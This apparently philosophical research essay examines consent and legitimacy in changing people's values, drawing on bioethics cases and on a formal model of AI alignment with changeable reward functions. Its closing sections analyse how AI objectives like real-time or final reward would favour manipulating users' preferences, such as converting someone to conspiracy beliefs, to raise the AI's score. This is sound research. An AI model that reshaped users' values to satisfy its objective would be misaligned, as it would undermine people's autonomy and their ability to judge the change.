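A better reply is to change only some of a person's values, so that she can judge the change by the rest. If the lawyer loses her ambition but still cares about honesty, her friends and her clients, she may notice that she has become careless with other people's problems, and regret it. Her approval is then worth something, because she could have withheld it. A treatment that altered all her values at once would remove this check.

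It also helps if she can give reasons that make sense to someone who hasn't changed. "I thought my parents would be ashamed, and when I asked them they weren't" is a reason her ambitious colleagues can assess. But she would say "Now I see that winning is worthless" after a successful treatment whether or not it was true. Other people's experiences are a further check. If some people who made the same change regret it and say why, the approval of the rest is more informative than if nobody ever objects.

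Under these replies, a person's later approval can count as evidence that the change was legitimate if the process left them able to disapprove. Approval cannot settle the question alone, because its weight depends on how the change came about.

### People who would fix their values for good

The believer who wants unshakeable certainty is asking to lose that ability on one subject. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a paper on how present choices might shape the very long-term future, discusses technology that would make this possible. People can now alter their beliefs and preferences only clumsily, but may in future be able to choose them precisely. According to the paper, this is most feasible for digital people, whose minds would be editable code. For biological people, it would require a much better understanding of the brain.

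A religious zealot who could alter his own beliefs might make himself certain that his religion is true, whatever the evidence. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for her party to prove her loyalty. Ordinary people might face social pressure to acquire a permanent horror of opinions their community condemned. Some preferences could also be self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher combined with a wish to keep wanting to obey. Forethought worries most about people who would also hold power for an extremely long time, since their early choices could shape everyone else's future.

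The goal-preservation argument seems to favour the zealot. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose goals change as it learns may want to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because any later change is a loss by its present goals. The zealot is consistent in the same way. If he is making a mistake, it is to judge every possible correction to his present view by that same view.

Respecting people's freedom includes letting them make irreversible choices, and they often do, by having children, getting sterilised or taking religious vows. Choosing to become unshakeably certain goes further than a vow, because it would bind a person's judgement as well as their conduct. A monk who has taken a vow for life can still come to think that he was wrong, and then break the vow or keep it unhappily. He can also renew it because he finds it still makes sense.

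The main difficulty is therefore whether the person can still question the change, more than whether it is permanent. A man who permanently lost a violent sexual urge could still think about whether he had been right to lose it. If he also became unable to consider any reason against his decision, he would have lost the ability to reassess it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can sell himself into slavery in the name of freedom, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The argument applies fairly well to the believer. We respect his decisions about religion largely because he can weigh reasons about it, and his request would end that ability. A serious objection comes from assisted death, which many people think a dying patient may choose even though it ends every capacity. If that choice can be justified, it is unclear why a choice to end a single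 capacity could not be.

One answer is that the dead patient does not have to live with a mistake, while the believer might live for fifty years in a religion whose leaders had started to abuse its members, unable to count the abuse as a reason to doubt anything they taught. His choice might still be justified, and his freedom may give other people a reason not to stop him by force. But choosing freely cannot make the change legitimate in the sense used here, because the process would destroy part of the agency it was supposed to leave intact.

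He might reply that doubt could lose him his salvation, which matters more than any freedom to reconsider. If his religion is true, he may be right about the stakes. But the same procedure would make him just as certain of a rival religion, so his certainty would give him no more reason to think he had chosen the true one. He would need to be sure of his religion before choosing the procedure, and he is asking for the procedure because he isn't sure.

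### Three requests compared

Two other requests are simpler than his. A landlord notices that he distrusts applicants with foreign names and wants to stop. A man whose wife is a devout Catholic wants to share her faith.

| Test | Losing a prejudice | Adopting a wife's faith | Unshakeable certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to have the new attitude | Yes | Yes, though perhaps for her sake | Yes |
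| He accepts the method | Yes, if he knows what it is | Depends on whether it is open inquiry or pressure | Yes |
| He can stop or turn back | Yes | Only if his marriage can survive it | Only until it works |
| He is coming to see something of value | Yes, other people's merits | Yes, if something in the religion itself draws him | No, he wants to stop looking |
| His later approval is informative | Yes, and others can check it | Somewhat, if he could have stayed unconvinced | No |

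The landlord's case is the easiest. His prejudice conflicts with his belief in fairness, and it probably rests on false ideas about how tenants behave. He can check his records to see whether he now accepts equally qualified applicants at the same rate. The case is harder if he asks his assistant to influence him without telling him when, on the grounds that he argues back whenever he notices. He would have consented to the hidden influence, but he would no longer know which of his new opinions he had reasons for. The assistant could show him the same evidence openly instead.

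Whether the husband's conversion is legitimate depends on what he asks for and whether his wife is pressuring him. Love is a good reason to want to share a faith, but it isn't evidence that the faith is true. If he goes to Mass for a year, reads, asks questions and finds that the prayers begin to mean something to him, he is doing what Daniel did with jazz. His wife may have prompted this, but she doesn't control the outcome. If she has threatened to leave, or if he tells an assistant to make him believe by Easter and keep him away from the objections, he has lost the chance to find out that he doesn't believe.

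The believer passes the tests of endorsement and accepted method as easily as the landlord does, so anyone who used only those tests would have to approve his request. But the request fails a further test, because he could not change course or later discover a mistake.

But he might be asking for more than he needs. He may be troubled every few months by the dread that comes with his doubts, not by the doubts themselves. He could learn to face the doubts without panic and talk to people who have kept their faith through long periods of uncertainty, and he would still be able to change his mind.

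## Whether consent given before the change still binds afterwards

Suppose the lawyer's wish to lose her ambition is legitimate. She has wanted it for years, nobody is pressing her, and she has spent enough time away from work to know that she likes a quieter life. A clinic offers her twelve monthly injections of a hypothetical drug that weakens ambition. She signs a form agreeing to all twelve. Because she expects to lose her nerve, she adds that the clinic should carry on even if she asks it to stop. After the fifth injection, she asks it to stop.

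### Three powers that consent might have

Her signature might have had three separate effects. It might have permitted the clinic to inject her, which would otherwise have been an assault. It might have obliged her to live with the result, so that she has no right to have it undone. And it might have allowed the clinic to override her when she protests.

Consent can have the first effect without the other two. If a woman agrees to give her brother a kidney, a surgeon may remove it. If she changes her mind on the way to the operating theatre, the surgeon has to stop, so her agreement did not license anyone to override her. She can't demand the kidney back once her brother has it, but that is because he now needs it and has a claim to it. If she had agreed only to have her ears pierced, she could let the holes close whenever she liked.

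So the lawyer can't complain that the clinic gave her the first five injections. But that doesn't mean she must put up with their effects if a doctor could safely reverse them, and it certainly doesn't mean the clinic may give her a sixth.

The licence to override is the most disputed of the three. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a woman named Jessica who went on a rope swing over a canyon. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent.

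The philosopher Tom Dougherty, by contrast, thinks that present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not if the person refusing is out of their mind. If a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and terror, begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may continue. Sun replies that pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent, and that calm people tend to underestimate both. She also thinks it should be harder to give consent than to withdraw it, because acting on someone's body without permission seriously wrongs them, while holding back despite having permission usually does not.

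The surgery is a difficult case for Sun, because a surgeon who walked away from an open wound might kill the patient. The lawyer's case is easier, because she is neither in agony nor panicking. Dougherty has an example closer to hers, which adapts the story of Odysseus. In the original, Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In Dougherty's version, the song of the "Subtle Sirens" permanently changes what a listener wants but leaves him calm and rational. If Odysseus then orders his crew to untie him, Dougherty thinks they must obey. Sun and Dougherty would therefore both tell the clinic to stop.

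Sun's conclusion covers only serious interference with the body, so a person can still irrevocably give away a painting. She considers two reasons why the body is different. One is that nobody can know enough in advance to give up the chance to change her mind. The other, which Sun prefers, is that consent exists partly to protect a person's bodily integrity, and the earlier self has no authority to deprive the later self of that protection.

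The clinic might hope that the lawyer will thank it when the course is over. Eric Chwang, another philosopher, defends the idea that later approval can justify an earlier intervention. As Sun explains his view, a person who consents communicates that she won't press charges or demand compensation, and she can do this after the event as well as before it. That may be true for a rope swing, but relying on later approval is dangerous when the intervention changes someone's values, because the remaining seven injections might produce the approval that was supposed to justify them.

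### Agreeing to what nobody can imagine

Even the lawyer's permission to begin is in doubt if she didn't know what she was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). On the standard theory of rational choice, a person decides how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a transformative experience blocks this calculation in two ways. The person can't tell how good the outcome would be to live through, because she can learn what it is like only by living through it. Her core preferences may also change, so she doesn't know whether to judge the outcome by her present preferences or her later ones.

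Suppose the lawyer somehow got past the first difficulty. She now scores a life of striving at 7 out of 10 and a quiet life at 4, but after treatment she would score them at 3 and 9. She should refuse treatment according to her present scores and accept it according to her later ones, and the theory doesn't specify which set to use. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can decide whether they want to discover, for its own sake, what the new life would be like. That may suit someone thinking of having a child, but it is little help to someone who wants relief from an illness.

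Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, recounts Paul's example of a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. His career and way of understanding the world rely on sound and touch. Doctors can tell him the success rate, but not what seeing would be like or whether his music would still matter to him. Paul doubts that the saxophonist understands enough to give informed consent.

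Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, applies this doubt to therapy with drugs such as psilocybin. Patients have to agree without knowing what the experience will be like or who they will be afterwards. Jacobs concludes that they cannot give informed consent to this part of the treatment.

Against this, Smith and Sisti, who also write on psychedelics, have argued that people validly agree to marry, move house or start psychotherapy without being able to imagine the results fully. Villiger thinks consent is easier to justify in these examples. A relationship or a course of psychotherapy changes someone gradually and gives them many chances to leave, and a person who dislikes a new city can move back. One psychedelic session can have a large effect that is hard to reverse, and nothing in ordinary life resembles it closely enough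 to help a patient imagine it.

Villiger nevertheless thinks that many patients can consent, because they know what their present life is like. He adapts McKinnon's argument about gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they don't transition, so they have good reason to do it even though they can't say exactly what life afterwards will be like. Similarly, a severely depressed woman who rates her life at 2 out of 10 can lose at most two points and gain up to eight. For somebody who rates their life at 8, the possible gain and loss are reversed, so it matters much more how good the unknown life would be.

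She also needs evidence that improvement is likely. Villiger cites a meta-analysis of psychedelic therapy in which 57% of patients responded and 45% reached remission. In two groups of studies, with 250 and 110 participants, 0.9% had negative symptoms after the sessions. The trials were small and closely supervised, and they excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. A patient can also learn more from them about how likely her symptoms are to improve than about her chance of losing a commitment she would now be sorry to lose.

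Villiger is more doubtful about people who take psychedelics to stop smoking. In one interview study, many such patients later described giving up cigarettes as one of the least important results of their treatment. Villiger infers that smoking hadn't been spoiling their lives and that they hadn't understood what the treatment would mean for them. The second inference is reasonable. The first is weaker, because smoking may have troubled these patients a great deal until the treatment changed what they thought important.

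In *Identity change and informed consent*, Witt (2017) objects to the usual practice of telling patients about identity changes as if they were ordinary side effects. Witt argues that this leads to mistakes because it misses complexities peculiar to decisions about identity change. Witt proposes a "perspective-sensitive account" under which patients can think systematically about the change and still give valid consent.

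The lawyer may see losing her ambition as a harm before treatment and a relief afterwards, whereas she would dislike a headache at either time. A doctor who lists the loss as a risk or a benefit is choosing between her earlier and later judgments of it. It would be more honest to tell her that she will probably judge the loss differently after the change, and to ask her to decide with that in mind.

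This also explains why Villiger's argument works best for severe illness. The depressed woman will think her depression was bad both before and after she recovers, so her reason for treatment still holds after the change. But the lawyer and her later self may disagree about whether she had anything that needed curing.

Consent law requires less than these philosophers do. A doctor generally has to disclose the material risks and reasonable alternatives, and the patient has to choose freely, but nobody has to predict her future values. That standard seems right for permission to begin, since otherwise hardly anyone could consent to having a baby. However, the less she knew when she consented, the weaker the case for holding her to that consent once she has learned more. Consent given without knowing how she would change can entitle the clinic to start the injections, but not to ignore what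 she says after the fifth.

### The Russian who did not trust his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries to bind his later self through his wife. He will inherit vast estates in a few years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

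Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. If the middle-aged man is the person she made the promise to, he can free her by asking. The young man tried to prevent this by telling her in advance that the older man would not be him. Parfit thinks she might understandably feel still bound, because the young man is no longer there to release her. He uses talk of successive selves to describe weak psychological connectedness, so he doesn't mean that the husband has literally died.

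Taken literally, the young Russian's claim would undermine his plan to give away the land. He hasn't inherited it yet, so if the man who will inherit it is somebody else, the young Russian is giving away that person's land. If they are the same man, the land is his to give, but he is also entitled to change his mind.

Treating the later self as a separate person can also justify restricting the earlier one, since people have less freedom to harm others than to harm themselves. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) considers whether this reasoning could justify doctors or courts in preventing patients from seriously harming their future selves. If it could, the lawyer would have less authority over her future ambition than she thought.

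There is still a good case for the wife to keep her promise. The peasants may have been relying on the land. She made the promise herself, and may think her husband is now making excuses for greed. She also only has to withhold a signature, not restrain him or put anything into his body. The clinic would have to inject a woman who was telling it not to, so the Russian's example offers little support for doing that.

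### Margo and advance directives

The case for obeying the earlier self is stronger when the later self can no longer make the decision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the example of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her had reported in a journal that she liked mystery novels, although her place in the book seemed to jump around at random. She painted much the same picture again and again, and the student called her one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

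Dworkin would say that her directive has authority. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still enjoys many experiences, but she had a critical interest in not ending her life in dementia. In Dworkin's view, people have a right to autonomy because it lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so her earlier decision, rather than her present wishes, expresses her autonomy in this sense. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He accepts that there may be other good reasons to treat her, but thinks treatment would violate her autonomy.

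Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in a 1995 article that many people care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. Margo may also have signed because she imagined dementia as constant misery. Her life with dementia has turned out otherwise, but she can no longer correct the mistake. Dresser thinks doctors should give more weight to the patient as she is now, who enjoys her life and doesn't know that she once wanted it to end.

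This is a serious problem for Dworkin. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to suffer, her happiness gives doctors a reason to think the directive doesn't cover her situation. But perhaps she knew she might be happy and found that prospect humiliating. Then her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken, and the doctors have to choose between what she valued and what she now enjoys.

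Another objection is that Margo, as she is now, is not the person who wrote the directive. If dementia has destroyed most of her memories, intentions and values, then on a psychological account of identity the competent woman who wrote it may no longer exist. Her directive would have no more authority over the present patient than over a stranger. Dresser used Parfit's work to raise this possibility in the 1980s.

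The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied in 1988 that this much psychological loss would probably leave no person at all. If enough of Margo remains for her to be a person, she is probably still the same person, and the directive is hers. Otherwise, there is no new person whose rights could override it. Buchanan thinks that some of the earlier person's interests can survive in either case, much as people's interests in what happens to their property survive their deaths. The objection doesn't arise on a biological account of identity, because Margo is the same living organism throughout.

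Buchanan's reply doesn't protect every directive, because it works only when the damage that ends one person leaves no other person behind. A future technology might replace nearly all of someone's memories and values and leave a fully competent adult. On a psychological account of identity, that adult could be a new person, in which case the earlier person would have had no right to decide anything for her.

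The lawyer's injections would not change her nearly so much, and unlike Margo, she would still be competent. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in advance. If he asks for blood while competent, his new decision replaces the old one. If he asks only because he has become deranged, Dworkin thinks the old decision stands. Precedent autonomy therefore doesn't let the lawyer's form override a later refusal she makes while competent.

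### The patient who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a patient in the Netherlands whose doctors could restore or remove his mental capacity by adjusting his deep brain stimulation. The 62-year-old man had advanced Parkinson's disease and had been receiving the stimulation for three years. It had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement and insight returned, but he could no longer get out of bed.

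The doctors could find no setting between the two states. With the stimulation off, the patient could live in a nursing home, clear-minded but severely physically disabled. With it on, he could live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation and entered a long-stay ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment order.

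Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, sees the case as a partial answer to Paul. Mania may be a transformative experience, but this man had already been through it and had also been bedridden without it. He could compare two lives he knew, which someone choosing irreversible brain surgery can't do. His knowledge wasn't perfect, since remembering mania is different from being manic, but he knew far more about it than the saxophonist could know about sight.

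The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the man might have chosen stimulation because he felt more authentic with it on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* criticises this as speculation, because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything he said. He might simply have hated being unable to move. In a later Dutch-language article, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note that nearly everyone has to revise their life story at some point, for example after a divorce, so a change of narrative identity isn't a problem in itself. They think the important question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating.

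His choice made it permissible to turn the stimulation back on. It also came close to permitting others to override him, since he knew that he would be manic and that the hospital could keep him on the ward if he wanted to leave. This is easier to accept than the lawyer's instruction to the clinic, partly because he would lack capacity while manic and partly because his doctors could restore it. They could switch the stimulation off periodically and ask whether he still wanted it. He might object even to that while manic, but once competent he would have little reason to object to a chance to reconsider.

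### Comparing choices with the device on and off

In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose using this reversibility as a general check. They distinguish two ways stimulation can affect a decision. It can move a patient above or below the legal threshold for capacity, as it did with the Dutch man. It can also change what a patient chooses while she remains competent throughout.

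They illustrate the second effect with an invented patient called Ruth, who has a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. She can have an operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or one that might remove the cancer but is harder to recover from. When the stimulator is on, her mood is low and she refuses the second operation. When it is off, she feels able to cope and wants that operation. She understands her options equally well in both states.

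Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer such patients the chance to decide twice, once in each state, with enough time in between for the effects of the previous setting to fade. If the answers agree, nothing more is needed. If they differ, the doctor could respond in five ways.

| Response | Reason for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her usual settings may change |
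| Follow the latest choice | She has had the most time and information | She may have spent only a short time in that state |
| Follow the earliest choice | Often made in her usual state | The timing is arbitrary, and the law would have to change |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | She can respond to her own arguments | She must still judge them in one state or the other |
| Change the treatments on offer until both choices agree | The disagreement disappears | It may leave her with little real choice |

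They don't say that one response is always best. They also don't assume that the patient is more authentic with the device off, because after years of use the stimulation may have become part of who she is. That caution is justified, but it means the comparison can show only that Ruth's choice depends on the stimulation, not which choice is really hers.

Ruth may decide to trust her pessimism less if she learns that it lifts within hours of switching the device off. Showing her the reasons she gave in the other state seems the most useful way to help her decide, though it also takes the most time. Doctors could try a similar comparison with short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate. It would be riskier for someone whose stimulator treats severe depression, since switching it off could bring back suicidal feelings. The comparison is useless for an irreversible change, because only records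 and other people's memories of the earlier self remain.

Meier and D'Sa state that a competent patient may refuse the check, and that under existing law an earlier competent decision doesn't bind a patient who is competent now.

### Self-binding directives

Some people with severe episodic illnesses want the power to bind their later selves, which the law denies to the lawyer. A person with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she will spend her savings, refuse treatment and insist that she has never felt better. While well, she can write a self-binding directive telling doctors to admit or treat her even if she then refuses. It differs from an ordinary psychiatric advance directive partly because she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*).

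The Netherlands is one of the few countries where the law provides for self-binding directives. It has done so since 2008, and a new law on compulsory mental health care replaced the original rules in January 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people have completed one and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The legal procedure is long and complicated, and many professionals know little about it.

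Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals with experience of directives and one policy expert. The main advantage they saw was early treatment. Without a directive, doctors usually have to wait until a patient meets the legal standard of serious harm. One patient said she never met that standard, so nobody could have admitted her in time. A psychologist recalled a patient whose stay could double if medication came late. The policy expert added that a directive may make compulsion unnecessary, because it reassures some people enough to continue treatment voluntarily. The researchers found their interviewees through professionals who already used directives, so these views may be more favourable than average.

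*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger survey of people with bipolar disorder in Britain. Of the 932 people who answered, 77% thought it a good idea for someone to be able to have their advance plan respected even if they disagreed with it during an episode, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

The researchers also analysed written reasons from 565 respondents. Support in this group was 82%, but the lower figure is a better guide to opinion in the survey because undecided people were much less likely to give a reason. Of the 463 supporters in the group, 411 (89%) said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One wrote that she wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as avoiding harm.

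Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking could still be valid when they were ill. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done and considered depression much more dangerous. Others worried that a directive could go out of date, and one feared that controlling relatives would take advantage of it.

We can't tell from the survey how common these views are among all people with bipolar disorder. It went to a charity's mailing list, and only about 5.6% of those contacted completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. But many respondents knew what they were endorsing, since about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law. Supporters were somewhat more likely to have been detained than opponents.

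The reasons matter more than the percentages here. Respondents said that they lost the ability to decide during an episode. They did not generally claim that the well self should rule because it came first or had better values. Gergel and colleagues contrast this reasoning with proposals that would enforce a directive even against a competent refusal. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after a loss of capacity.

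Impaired capacity explains why overriding a refusal need not be disrespectful. If a woman in a manic episode can't weigh the dangers of refusing treatment, someone has to decide for her, and her earlier self is a better choice than a doctor who has never met her. This is also why mistakes about capacity are so serious. The people Potthoff and colleagues spoke to in Germany feared that doctors might wrongly judge that a patient lacked capacity during a crisis, or wrongly deny that it had returned, and suggested that more than one psychiatrist should assess it.

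### When the later self is competent but different

The argument for self-binding is much weaker when the person has not lost capacity. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, examine patients in Sweden who asked doctors to detain them because they feared their own suicidal impulses. Such patients are usually competent, even in a crisis. Lundahl and colleagues argue that a doctor who later detained them would therefore be overriding a competent person, even though defenders might call it self-paternalism because the patient chose it. The evidence that detention helps these patients is also poor, and detention may make them less able to cope with later crises.

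Defenders could instead argue that the earlier wish is more authentic, but Lundahl and colleagues answer that this assumes what it needs to prove. A doctor faced with two conflicting wishes usually can't tell which is more authentic, and will probably choose the one that leads to the better result. If a new desire could never be as authentic as an old one, nobody could change their mind, and a competent person could become "a prisoner of her previous self".

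*Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* describes a proposal by Müller and colleagues that includes Ulysses contracts, a form of self-binding, for personality changes caused by brain treatments. Such a contract could help a patient who becomes manic, but it would be much harder to justify if he became calmer, less religious or less interested in his job, and could clearly explain why he liked the change.

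If earlier consent governs only when the later self lacks capacity, that rule still needs an exception for impairment caused by the change itself. The believer who asks for unshakeable certainty might lose the ability to weigh any reason for reversing it. Without the exception, his request would become binding because the procedure had damaged him, and a clinic would be safer destroying a patient's judgement completely than leaving him able to object. In such cases, it matters whether overriding the person would help restore his ability to decide.

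| Person | Can they make the decision now? | What following the earlier wish would do |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with a self-binding directive for mania | Probably not, during a severe episode | Help her recover the ability to decide, including about the directive |
| The Dutch patient | Not while stimulated | Keep him manic, though doctors can restore his capacity and ask again |
| Margo | No | End her life, with no chance of recovery |
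| The lawyer after five injections | Yes | Continue a change that she now competently refuses |
| The believer after the procedure | Perhaps not, on this subject | Preserve the damage that stops him from reconsidering |

The lawyer's old signature still has some force, because it means the clinic didn't wrong her by starting the treatment. She is also still bound by ordinary commitments she made along the way. If she resigned and her firm hired somebody else, she can't demand her job back just because her ambition has returned. If she took a client's money before the treatment, she still owes the client the work, even if she now cares little about it.

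Her earlier reasons are also evidence she may want to consider. Suppose she wrote before the first injection that she expected to panic around the fifth month, when colleagues began to overtake her. She also wrote that she had felt the same panic during every holiday and had been glad each time that she ignored it. The clinic can show her the note and ask whether this is the panic she predicted. She might recognise the feeling and decide to continue. If she still says no, the clinic has to stop.

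## Whose preferences the assistant serves after the change

Suppose an ambitious lawyer finishes a course of injections at a clinic and now prefers a quiet life. The clinic's involvement can end there, but her assistant will go on planning her weeks and drafting her messages. If a client asks her to lead the biggest case of the year, the assistant could draft the reply she would have wanted when she set it up, or the one she would want now. If the assistant also helped to change her, it has had some influence over the wishes it now has to satisfy.

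### A model in which preferences can change

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and assume that one fixed function represents a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, each action available to the AI has some probability of changing the state of the world or the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. A state of mind, written θ, includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

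In their simplest example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. An AI that follows his present reward function should never show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while one that follows the believer's reward function should always show it.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Learning more about Bob would not help, because in the model the AI already knows all his possible preferences and how they would change. Someone still has to decide which version of Bob should supply the scores, and the scores alone are not enough to decide this. The same scores could describe a case in which the AI introduces Bob to opera,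 and he dreads the first few evenings but then acquires a lifelong pleasure.

### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

Let *R*(θ, *t*) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step *t*. Let θ(*t*) be the person's actual state of mind at that step, and suppose the AI plans over *H* steps. Each objective below sums the scores from step 0 to step *H* − 1.

| Objective | Total to maximise | Whose scores count |
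|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(θ(*t*), *t*) | Each self scores the time it lives through |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(θ(0), *t*) | The self at the start scores everything |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(θ(*H*), *t*) | The self at the end scores everything, including earlier steps |

Real-time reward favours converting Bob whenever the AI plans more than two steps ahead, even though the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. The AI loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. Final reward favours converting him even over a single step, because it leaves out what Bob thinks at the start.

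An AI that maximises initial reward can't raise its score by changing the person's preferences, but this objective has two weaknesses. One is lock-in. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he stops believing. The other is that the AI may change a person's preferences in order to satisfy the original ones. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. An assistant that maximised initial reward would still push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he would score every step at −10.

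The other five objectives try to avoid these problems.

| Objective | What the AI does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the scores of the selves the person would have become without the AI | It treats that course as good enough, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Maximises real-time reward, but only in ways that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | It rules out beneficial changes too, and often leaves the AI nothing to do |
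| Myopic | Maximises only the score for the next step | It can favour clickbait, which pleases now and destroys trust later, and it makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | Uses the scores of one state of mind that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice, and pursuing those preferences can still change them |
| Unanimous improvement, called ParetoUD | Considers only policies that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, then picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off | Inaction may be the only policy left |

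An assistant following the constrained objective would refuse any identity-altering change that needed its help, however sensible the request. Unanimous improvement would allow some of these changes.

### The lawyer's next ten years

Suppose the assistant has two options. It can do nothing, and the lawyer will keep her values and live ten more ambitious years. Or it can arrange a hypothetical treatment that removes her ambition overnight, and she will live ten quiet years. She scores each year out of 10, and with her current values, she gives an ambitious year a score of 6.

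In case A, her request is an impulse after a terrible week. Her earlier self gives a quiet year only 4, while her later self gives a quiet year 9 and an ambitious one 2. In case B, she has wanted the change for a long time. Her earlier self gives a quiet year 7, and her later self gives the same scores as in case A. In case C, her earlier self also gives a quiet year 7, but her later self regrets the change and gives a quiet year 3 and an ambitious one 6.

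Under real-time reward, the ten quiet years in case A total 90, because the later self lives through them and scores each at 9. Inaction totals 60, because without the change she stays ambitious and scores each year at 6. Under initial reward, the quiet years total only 40, because the earlier self scores them. The table lists the total for the change first and the total for inaction second.

| Case | Real-time | Initial | Final | Does every self prefer the change to inaction? |
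|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: impulse | 90 to 60, change | 40 to 60, do nothing | 90 to 60, change | No. The earlier self prefers inaction by 60 to 40 |
| B: considered wish | 90 to 60, change | 70 to 60, change | 90 to 60, change | Yes. The earlier self prefers it by 70 to 60 and the later self by 90 to 20 |
| C: regret | 30 to 60, do nothing | 70 to 60, change | 30 to 60, do nothing | No. The later self prefers inaction by 60 to 30 |

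Everyone agrees about case B. In case A, maximizing either real-time or final reward would mean giving the lawyer a life she thinks is worse than her own, because the treatment would turn her into someone who is easily pleased. In case C, maximizing initial reward would mean choosing ten years that the woman living them would score at 3.

Real-time and final reward agree here only because the treatment works on the first night. Suppose the assistant moved the lawyer into a quiet life at once but did not change her values until just before the tenth year. In case A, this plan would score 4 for each of nine years and 9 for the last under real-time reward, a total of 45, so an assistant maximising real-time reward would reject it. Under final reward, the plan would still score 90. An assistant maximising final reward could therefore make someone unhappy for nine years, provided she approved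 in the tenth.

Cases B and C look identical when the lawyer asks, because her earlier self gives the same scores in both, so the assistant would have to estimate how likely she is to regret the change. If *p* is the probability of case B, the expected real-time reward from the change is 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which exceeds 60 only if *p* is more than one half. Initial reward does not depend on *p*. Requiring every possible self to agree would forbid the change if there were any chance of regret. That is too strict for most important choices, since hardly any are free of that risk.

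The calculation also leaves out the lawyer's request for the change. In this model, a reward function scores events, not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model can only indirectly express preferences about being influenced. The lawyer's second-order preference counts only to the extent that it raises her score for a quiet year. She might care about who makes the change, or want to become less ambitious through her own efforts, but the totals would include neither wish.

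### Weighing past, present and future selves

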